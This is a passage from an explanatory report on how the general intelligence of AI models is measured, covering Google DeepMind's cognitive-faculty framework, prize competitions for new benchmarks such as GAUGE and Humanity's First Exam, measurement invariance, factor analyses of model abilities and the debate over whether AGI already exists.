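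However, a tool can change what a test measures. If a system answers questions about historical events by searching the web, the test measures how well it searches and reveals little about its memory. Psychologists normally restrict tools for this reason. Burnell and colleagues would decide case by case which tools to allow, but they insist that people taking the test should have the same tools as the machine.

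This makes the comparison fairer, but the questions still don't test the system's memory. Suppose a system with web access gets 95% of the history questions right, while people average 40% without the web and 93% with it. The system would look far better than people in the first comparison and about equal to them in the second. Neither result would show how much history the system remembers. To measure that, the tester would have to turn off the search tool, as the AGI score's memory tests require.

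### From faculties to real work

Burnell and colleagues have good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to relate to performance in the real world. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding would probably handle complicated dealings with people badly. But they accept that researchers still have much to learn about these relationships and need empirical work to demonstrate them. Until that work is done, the statements about how the three hypothetical systems would do in the real world are untested predictions.

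Prunty and colleagues have started to connect cognitive profiles with jobs. They compare such a profile to knowing that an athlete can clear a bar at two metres, which is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights. They chose 18 abilities and had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability the questions in existing benchmarks required. They used six AI systems' results on those questions to estimate the systems' abilities. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was for their work.

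The AI systems had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, and different work activities tended to rely on the same core abilities. Prunty and colleagues combined the two sets of results to estimate which tasks best suited each system. However, the scores don't show whether a system is good enough to do a task, and the researchers recommend a trial before anyone relies on it. Employees may also be wrong about which abilities their work requires. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the profiles of many systems and checking whether the separate faculty scores predict success at work better than a single overall score.

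### Profiles of real systems so far

As of early December 2026, no published profile of a real system appeared to cover all ten faculties and use the human sample Burnell and colleagues proposed. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about software that regulates the behaviour of AI agents, uses the ten faculties to classify what the software affects, but does not measure an agent's complete profile. In September, AGI Society found that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly tested on GPT-6 Astra.

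The closest results use a different list of abilities and much older models. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted parts of a standard adult IQ test for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o. Isaac Galatzer-Levy also worked on the DeepMind framework. The models generally scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and visual puzzles, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 10th percentile, compared with the 99.9th on verbal comprehension.

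Human tests measure further progress poorly when models score at the very top or bottom of the scale. The human digit-repetition test, for example, stops at nine digits, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a version with up to 1,600. They used this and eight other new tests to compare later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models improved greatly overall, but they solved algebra problems more easily in words than in equivalent pictures, and they made slower progress at noticing what was missing from an image. These tests compare models only with one another, so they don't show what percentage of people the newer models would outperform.

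A full profile also requires tests that did not exist when Burnell and colleagues published their framework. They considered existing benchmarks useful for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. The largest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google opened a prize competition for tests of these five faculties.

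## Prize competitions for building cognitive tests

Most AI prizes reward people for solving a test. The 2025 ARC competition, for example, set a target of 85% on a private set of puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Faisal reports that four teams passed the same mark in 2026 and shared a $150,000 bonus.

Google DeepMind needed a prize for designing tests rather than solving them, because five of the ten cognitive faculties in its framework had few good tests. No score determines the winner of such a prize, so someone has to judge the tests themselves. If every model fails a new test, the test may have exposed an important weakness, or it may have confusing instructions or a wrong answer key.

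The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had already used prizes to assemble Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They drew on a $500,000 prize fund to pay members of the public $5,000 or $500 for each winning question, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025). Google DeepMind instead wanted whole benchmarks, each with its own tasks and scoring rule.

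### The Kaggle hackathon

Burnell and colleagues announced the competition on 17 March 2026, the day they released their framework. They ran it with Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science contests. Entrants had until 16 April to design a test of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. They could build it on Kaggle's new Community Benchmarks platform and try it on a selection of leading models.

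Half of the $200,000 went to prizes for individual faculties, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty. The other half paid for four grand prizes of $25,000 for the best entries overall. Setting aside prizes for each faculty ensured that even those that are awkward to test, such as social cognition, would have two paid winners, however strong the entries on other faculties were.

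According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, the organisers wanted tests that separate reasoning from recall, which general benchmarks mix together. A large set of ordinary exam questions would not have separated the two, though it would have been much easier to produce in a month.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V., researchers at the media and AI company Eros. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, users of the forum Hacker News called another grand-prize winner "blatant AI slop" and complained that the judges had failed to notice. The article doesn't identify the entry or any mistake in its tasks, so it is weak evidence about the test's quality.

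### GAUGE and acting on uncertainty

GAUGE's full title describes its subject as the gap between what language models know and what they do about it. A model can accurately report low confidence in an answer and still give that answer. For a hospital or a government office, giving the answer matters more than reporting the low confidence, because staff may act on the answer without seeing the report.

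The test has three stages, runs over several turns, and uses questions from mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), the test measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether the model changes its behaviour when it is unsure, and whether its confidence and its decisions are connected. The model may abstain (decline to answer). The researchers tested eight models from four families.

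A hypothetical example shows why accurate confidence is not enough. Suppose three models are each given 100 questions. Each reports 90% confidence on 50 of them and 50% on the rest, and all three are well calibrated, so their answers would be right about 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining earns nothing.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points |
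|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Answers only when 90% confident | 45 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A test based only on confidence ratings would rank the three models equally. The points separate them and also show that refusing everything does not solve the problem.

The best behaviour depends on the penalty, however. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a model should answer when its confidence is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). This threshold is 75% with a penalty of three points and zero with no penalty, in which case the model that answers everything wins by 70 points to 45. A model that guesses in such a test may therefore have poor control over its behaviour, or it may be responding as if there were no penalty for wrong answers, as in many exams. Testers can only tell these apart if they state the penalty. Even then, a developer might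 be able to change the result by instructing the model to be more cautious, without improving its ability to judge its answers.

Eros Innovation's announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gap was in the eight models, but independent work supports the idea that a gap exists. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence models report in static settings with their behaviour in interactive ones, and found that the two don't align. They point out that researchers usually use fixed sets of questions and answers to check methods for measuring a model's confidence, although companies increasingly use models to take actions with serious consequences. Good results on the fixed questions may give those companies false reassurance.

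### Scheduling shifts

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* presents a competition entry that tests planning, one of the executive functions. The model has to assign employees to shifts while obeying constraints. Such problems are hard because each choice limits later ones. For example, giving someone the Friday night shift may leave nobody free to open on Saturday morning.

The tester can automatically generate new problems as large as needed. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 assignment slots. If a slot is one employee on one possible shift, then with three shifts a day, the smallest problem would cover five employees for a week and the largest 40 employees for four weeks.

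OR-Tools, Google's free optimisation software, calculates the best possible schedule for each problem. The tester scores the model's schedule from 0 to 100 by comparing it with this optimum. Partial credit is important because most models might fail every large problem on a pass-or-fail test.

The average score across all models tested fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The table shows the four models with the highest overall averages.

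| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

A tester who used only small problems would have concluded that three of these models plan almost perfectly. The models' ranking also changes with problem size. Opus 4.6 was the worst of the four on small and medium problems but second best on large ones. Its score dropped only six points from medium to large problems, while GPT-5.4's dropped 54. Gemma 4, a fairly small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4 on average.

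The entrant argues that the design isolates planning from general reasoning and shows the limit of each model's planning ability. The first claim is doubtful because a larger problem also requires a model to track more details and write a longer answer without slips, so a model with a sound plan could still score low. One check would be to give models a long schedule that needs little planning and see whether their scores also fall.

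The scores also don't show how the models compare with people, because they are measured against an optimum found by software. An office manager working by hand would probably do badly with 3,360 slots, so a score of 53.8 could be far above the human level. A model that scored lower would not necessarily have a weakness by the human standard of Google DeepMind's framework.

### Humanity's First Exam

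Burnell and colleagues had asked for some tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test made entirely of such tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 short prompts, some with pictures. In one, the test-taker must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, the test-taker must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

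The researchers began with mistakes that people had shared on social media after companies released new models. They used these and other examples to put together 500 trial prompts. From these prompts they identified 23 skills, and then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and need no expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

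The final version covers 20 skills. Its prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models could not search the web or run code.

The exam's main measure, "family pass^4", is unusually strict. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers. Many benchmarks report accuracy on one attempt (pass@1), or give credit if any of several attempts succeeds (pass@*k*). Kelly and colleagues also calculated a lenient score, family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving the family at least once. They call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the Family Reliability Gap.

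The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt and 100% on the lenient family score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single attempt and a strict score of 92.4%. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

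Astra's errors on these easy questions must cluster in a few families. If they fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), and Astra did much better than that. It is almost perfectly consistent on the other families. Even in the few where it makes errors, it is sometimes right, as its lenient score of 100% shows.

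The clustering of errors matters to anyone deciding where to use a model. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound over a long task. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would have less than an even chance of getting through 23 steps without a mistake. If they cluster in certain kinds of task instead, a company that avoids those tasks could get much better results than this calculation predicts, and one that uses the model for them would get worse results.

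Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the exam's prompts included pictures. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Khoja and Hiscott similarly found that models had more trouble perceiving visual puzzles than solving them.

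The exam doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. The selection may also favour some companies. Of the five models used to pick the questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the exam tests the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more than those of OpenAI's models, which took the top two places.

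People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, which the best models beat. The raters' score can't be compared with the strict measure, which requires 16 correct answers. A person who answered 90.8% of questions correctly and made errors at random would meet that standard in only 21% of families. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher. Measuring it would require asking people the same kinds of question repeatedly.

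Leading models have improved considerably on the exam over the past six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. To keep the exam difficult, the company is running a three-week contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise, not cash.

### What the prize money buys

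Competitions are a cheap way to get many different tests. The March hackathon could reward up to 14 entries for $200,000. The two described above have almost nothing in common, and a single research team would be unlikely to think of both. When entrants publish their code, others can also run the tests on later models. This is useful when results become outdated as quickly as the scheduling scores, where newer models have since overtaken every model in the table.

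Checking the tests is harder, especially if a contest asks for questions that models get wrong. A question with a mistake in its answer key easily qualifies, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the public submits 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. Models solve 90% of the other 950, leaving 95 that they fail. If the organisers keep every question that models appear to fail, they will have 145, and about a third of those will be faulty, compared with 5% of the original submissions.

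Humanity's Last Exam shows that faulty answers can be common. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its answer fully. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

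Simple questions have an advantage because almost anyone can check the answers. The four raters for Humanity's First Exam would probably have noticed if an answer key gave the wrong number of coffee mugs, while an error in a question about an obscure chemical reaction would be harder to catch. But raters can only confirm that the answers are right, which doesn't prove that a test of attention measures attention.

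Keeping the questions secret is also difficult. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam and keeps the other 432 private. A question from a public contest is harder to protect, since its author knows it and may already have shown it to others. The scheduling test avoids this problem by generating new problems. A developer could still train a model on millions of similar schedules, much as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its early puzzles.

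The human baseline is the most expensive missing part. In the human study for ARC-AGI-3, basic payments to participants alone came to more than $55,000, over twice the hackathon's largest prize. An entrant would also have had to recruit and test people within the month-long submission period, and pay them before knowing whether the entry would win.

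## Whether the tests measure what they claim to measure

Testers who care only about one task, such as playing chess, can watch a program do it and don't have to ask which ability the test measures. Hernández-Orallo argues that testing on specific tasks suits specialised systems, but that testers should evaluate general systems by their abilities, because such systems have to solve problems they have never faced before. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to infer it from performance. Psychologists have spent decades checking such inferences for people, but a memory test that passed those checks may still measure something else in a machine.

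### Measurement invariance

Hou and colleagues gave language models digit-repetition tasks, which don't necessarily test the same ability in models as in people. People's digit span, the longest series they can repeat, depends on short-term memory, but the models could simply copy the digits.

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Test-takers with equal ability should then have the same expected score, regardless of group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and concludes that nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without first checking for it.

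The usual check relies on a simple formula:

Expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is the expected score of someone with average ability, and the loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose that people's expected digit span is 6 + 1 × memory, where memory is measured in standard deviations from the human average. A person who repeats nine digits would have a better memory than 99.8% of people. If nine digits is the longest series in the test, the formula for a model that copies the digits might be 9 + 0 × memory. A tester who applied the human formula to the model's score of 9 would conclude that it had an exceptional memory, but the model would have scored 9 however good or bad its memory was.

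A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings be equal. If an awkward interface lowered every model's span by one digit, the formula for models would be 5 + 1 × memory. The tester could still say that a two-digit gain meant the same improvement for a model as for a person, but not that a model with a span of 6 had an average human memory. Google DeepMind's proposed profiles require more than metric invariance because they rank a machine's score among people's scores.

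Researchers can check for invariance by estimating the formula separately for a sample of people and a sample of models. The clearest failure so far involves questionnaires. Psychologists often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I love parties" and "I prefer to be alone", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

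This shows that a scale that works well for people can measure something different in models. It doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way, because a habit of agreeing won't help a model with arithmetic. Failures of invariance also vary in severity. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider the strict requirement excessive, and that a well-known index of social values doesn't meet it even across human cultures. A digit-span test with a loading of zero is a much worse case, because its score contains no information about memory.

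### How abilities cluster across models

Factor analysis of people's test scores produced the groups of abilities in CHC theory. If scores from many language models formed the same groups, that would be a good reason to use those groups for machines.

Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's framework, co-wrote one of the first studies of this question, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Burnell and his colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

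Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards. A second method designed for small samples gave similar factors. But some tasks did not group with others that supposedly tested the same ability. For example, two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the reasoning factor, while a test of social bias was strongly related to it.

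Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They left out short-term memory because there was no standard test of it for language models, but suggested that the size of a model's context window might serve as a rough substitute.

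Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, versus 40–50% in people. The four expected groups did not appear. Besides the general factor, the researchers found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

Individual correlations show how badly the human categories fitted. Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, and a set of elementary mathematics problems were both supposed to measure fluid reasoning. They correlated at only 0.45, while HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test. Averaging the two "reasoning" tests would therefore combine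 two rather different measures.

Studies from 2026 also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks, and treats this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, but as many as three were distinguishable from chance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for the models' skill at letter analogies, which they took as evidence that it wasn't just reasoning ability. However, a single type of puzzle is an imperfect measure of reasoning, so controlling for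 it could leave much of the models' general ability in the results.

The general factor may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The paper suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the first group contained eight models and the second only four, too few to establish a trend.

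The same paper subtracts the general factor from five benchmarks and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. It interprets this as evidence of competing specialisms that the general factor had hidden, but much of the pattern comes from the arithmetic. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, as these did, subtracting it leaves remainders that roughly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One is between hard mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other is between school arithmetic and programming.

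### What a shared factor could mean

A general factor is a statistical summary, and several causes could produce it. One is model size. Suppose model size correlates at 0.8 with each of ten tests and nothing else connects them. Every pair of tests would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a standard analysis would find one component accounting for about 68% of the variation. This is close to the published results, even though the tests would have no mental ability in common.

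Model size correlated positively with all three factors in the real data from the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary factor models mistake size for a capability, and it offers an alternative that fits the data more economically. But in the sample that Ilić and Gignac used, the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size accounted for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor.

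Release date is another possible cause, because newer models tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. Removing this trend lowered the general factor's share only from 90% to 77%.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A model trained on more of this text will know more about both law and medicine, even if the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated. The specialised-knowledge tests that Ilić and Gignac used correlated at 0.98 or more, as one would expect if the models had learned all the answers from a single body of text. A proper check would need many models trained on very different material, and few such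 models exist.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the general factor in people. Some think it reflects one underlying capacity, and others think it arises because different tests draw on overlapping processes. But it has a long record of predicting success at school and work, and the general factor in machines has no comparable record.

A general factor also doesn't measure how capable the models are. Weak models can have a strong general factor if those that are slightly better at one test are also slightly better at the others. Ilić and Gignac called the factor they found "artificial general ability" rather than AGI, partly because none of their tests covered spatial ability. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or learned expertise.

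### A review of 445 benchmarks

Factor studies can only use the tests that exist, and many of those tests have basic weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading AI conferences up to 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers, and what evidence its creators gave for their claims.

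About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, as benchmarks for "harmlessness" often do, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted one. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 32% compared models with people.

Only 16% used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty of their results. Without this information, small differences between models are hard to interpret. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. On a 100-question test, their scores would differ by at least four points about half the time by chance alone, and a ranking would show one as better.

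When two reviewers assessed the same papers for the review, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and it ends before the AGI score, ARC-AGI-3 and Google DeepMind's competition. It shows how researchers usually built benchmarks, but it can't establish whether any of these newer tests is valid.

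Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
- Remove or control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the ability.
- Explain the limits of any questions reused from older tests.
- Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
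- Report uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the intended ability.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure and how it relates to real uses.

Testers can easily overlook the third recommendation when they borrow exams written for people. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

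The reviewers apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but the problems also require reading comprehension. The reviewers therefore want more evidence before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. A company that reports a high GSM8K score under the heading "reasoning" is claiming more than the test supports.

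### Contamination and changes of wording

GSM8K also provides evidence of contamination. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which probably means the models had seen some of the original questions or close copies. The size of the drop can indicate how much a model memorised. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the problems it hasn't seen. It will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72% on the old test and 60% on a new one. The calculation works only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, which testers can check by giving both sets to people.

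Contamination also undermines comparisons between models. If only one of two models has memorised the answers, the test lacks measurement invariance even between machines.

Private questions solve only part of the problem. A model may still have memorised part of an answer or closely related material. When many researchers spend years trying to improve scores on one benchmark, they also tend to keep the methods that happen to suit it. Bean and colleagues compare this to contamination because scores rise faster than the underlying ability, even if no developer has trained on the questions.

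Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Exams for people rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, because examiners can usually assume that a student who understands one version will understand another. Bean and colleagues warn that testers can't assume this about language models, and recommend including variations. A tester who reuses a human exam unchanged can't tell how much of the score depends on the wording. Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem by asking each question in four versions.

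### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose a way to determine what a test measures without relying on its name. They rate each question on 18 scales by what it requires of the test-taker. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is, which helps to detect contamination, and how long a competent person would need to answer it. They separately measure how hard the answer is to guess.

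Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the examinee must say where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with numbers. The scale for time deals with a common trick for making tests harder. A question that contains ten simple sums is easier to get wrong than one with a single sum, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. The scheduling test in Google DeepMind's competition raised a similar issue, because its larger problems were also longer.

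OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written instructions and three examples for each level, because human raters would have been too slow and expensive. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't match their descriptions. A civil service exam that supposedly tested logical reasoning also depended considerably on several other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one. Microsoft's article on the method, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests' demands differ so much.

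To measure a model's ability on a scale, the researchers find the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They use only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a model doesn't lose credit for logic because it lacked an obscure fact. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more hard questions could push that percentage below 40% but wouldn't change the 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas factors can change when researchers add models to the sample.

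Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict success. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives each method's average AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it answered incorrectly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

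| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Summaries of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful, but they worked less well there for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar ones, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The leading models of 2026 also reason at length, so 0.71 is probably the better guide to how well the ratings work for them. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct, and in the 2025 paper the predictions for GPT-4o reached that figure only on familiar tasks.

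The 18 scales predict success well, but they may not measure 18 separate abilities. Several were closely correlated, and the researchers found that six scales predicted success about as well as all 18. The ratings also reflect how demanding a question seems to people and to GPT-4o. The questions in Humanity's First Exam would presumably get low ratings on almost every scale, so the method would predict success on the kind of question that models get absurdly wrong.

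Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* is an ongoing independent comparison of prediction methods. Teams submitted programs that estimate the chance that a given AI system answered an unseen question correctly. The organisers score each estimate by its squared difference from the result, so lower scores are better, and a program that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. They treat the same model in two harnesses as two systems. Submissions closed on 30 November 2026, and the organisers planned to begin their analysis the next day.

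### People as the only agreed example

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for building tests around human abilities, because people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Burnell and colleagues treat human capabilities as a key reference point in Google DeepMind's framework for a similar reason. Most definitions of AGI require a system to match people, so a tester has to know what people can do.

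The argument is a good reason to use a list of human abilities when deciding what to test. Factor analysis can't discover an ability that none of the tests require. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study that their three factors may reflect the 27 tasks as much as the models. Researchers who relied only on popular AI benchmarks might never have noticed that a model couldn't remember anything from one day to the next, but they would have checked for this if they had started from a list of human abilities.

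The argument is weaker as a reason to expect machines to need the same abilities, because a single example can't show which of its features are essential. People need short-term memory to follow a long calculation in their heads, but a system that can reread every step may not. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that some aspects of human thought are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities that people lack. A list based on people would leave those abilities out.

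The argument also does not show that human tests work on machines, or that categories of human ability are the right ones for machines' skills. The evidence on the second point is mixed. The CHC groups did not appear in the data from 591 models, and in CogBattery, the study of 54 models described earlier, groups based on psychological theory predicted scores no better than random groups did. But the demand scales also grew out of research on people and animals, and they predicted success on new benchmarks better than methods that did not use such concepts.

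Comparing systems that have similar overall scores but differ greatly on one faculty could help settle the question. If every faculty matters, as Burnell and colleagues expect, these systems should fail at different real-world tasks. Working memory would be a good faculty to test first because experts disagree about it. It makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Zhou and colleagues leave it out because they consider it uninformative about AI systems. If they are right, a low working memory score should not help predict which tasks a system will fail at.

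## Arguments over whether AGI already exists

Some scholars think AGI already exists. They argue that anyone would call a person generally intelligent if that person could do the range of things language models can do. They make this argument without deciding which faculties a machine needs.

### Generality through language

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the time already had the key property, generality, even though they invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

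The essay describes five kinds of generality. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sometimes sound as well as text, and use dozens of languages. The fifth kind, "instructability", matters most to the argument. The builders of a narrow system choose its task in advance and collect examples of it, whereas a language model can take on a task from a description alone, including tasks its designers never imagined. One example in the essay is a request for "equiantonyms", defined in the request as opposites with the same number of letters. A model that answers "warm" and "cool" has applied a rule it may never have seen before.

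Agüera y Arcas later explained to Musser why language has this effect. A program that predicts the next word of any text has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

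The essay makes a better case for how many tasks the models can do than for how well they do them. It describes them as competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, put into words and score, but Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots as only Emerging at most tasks.

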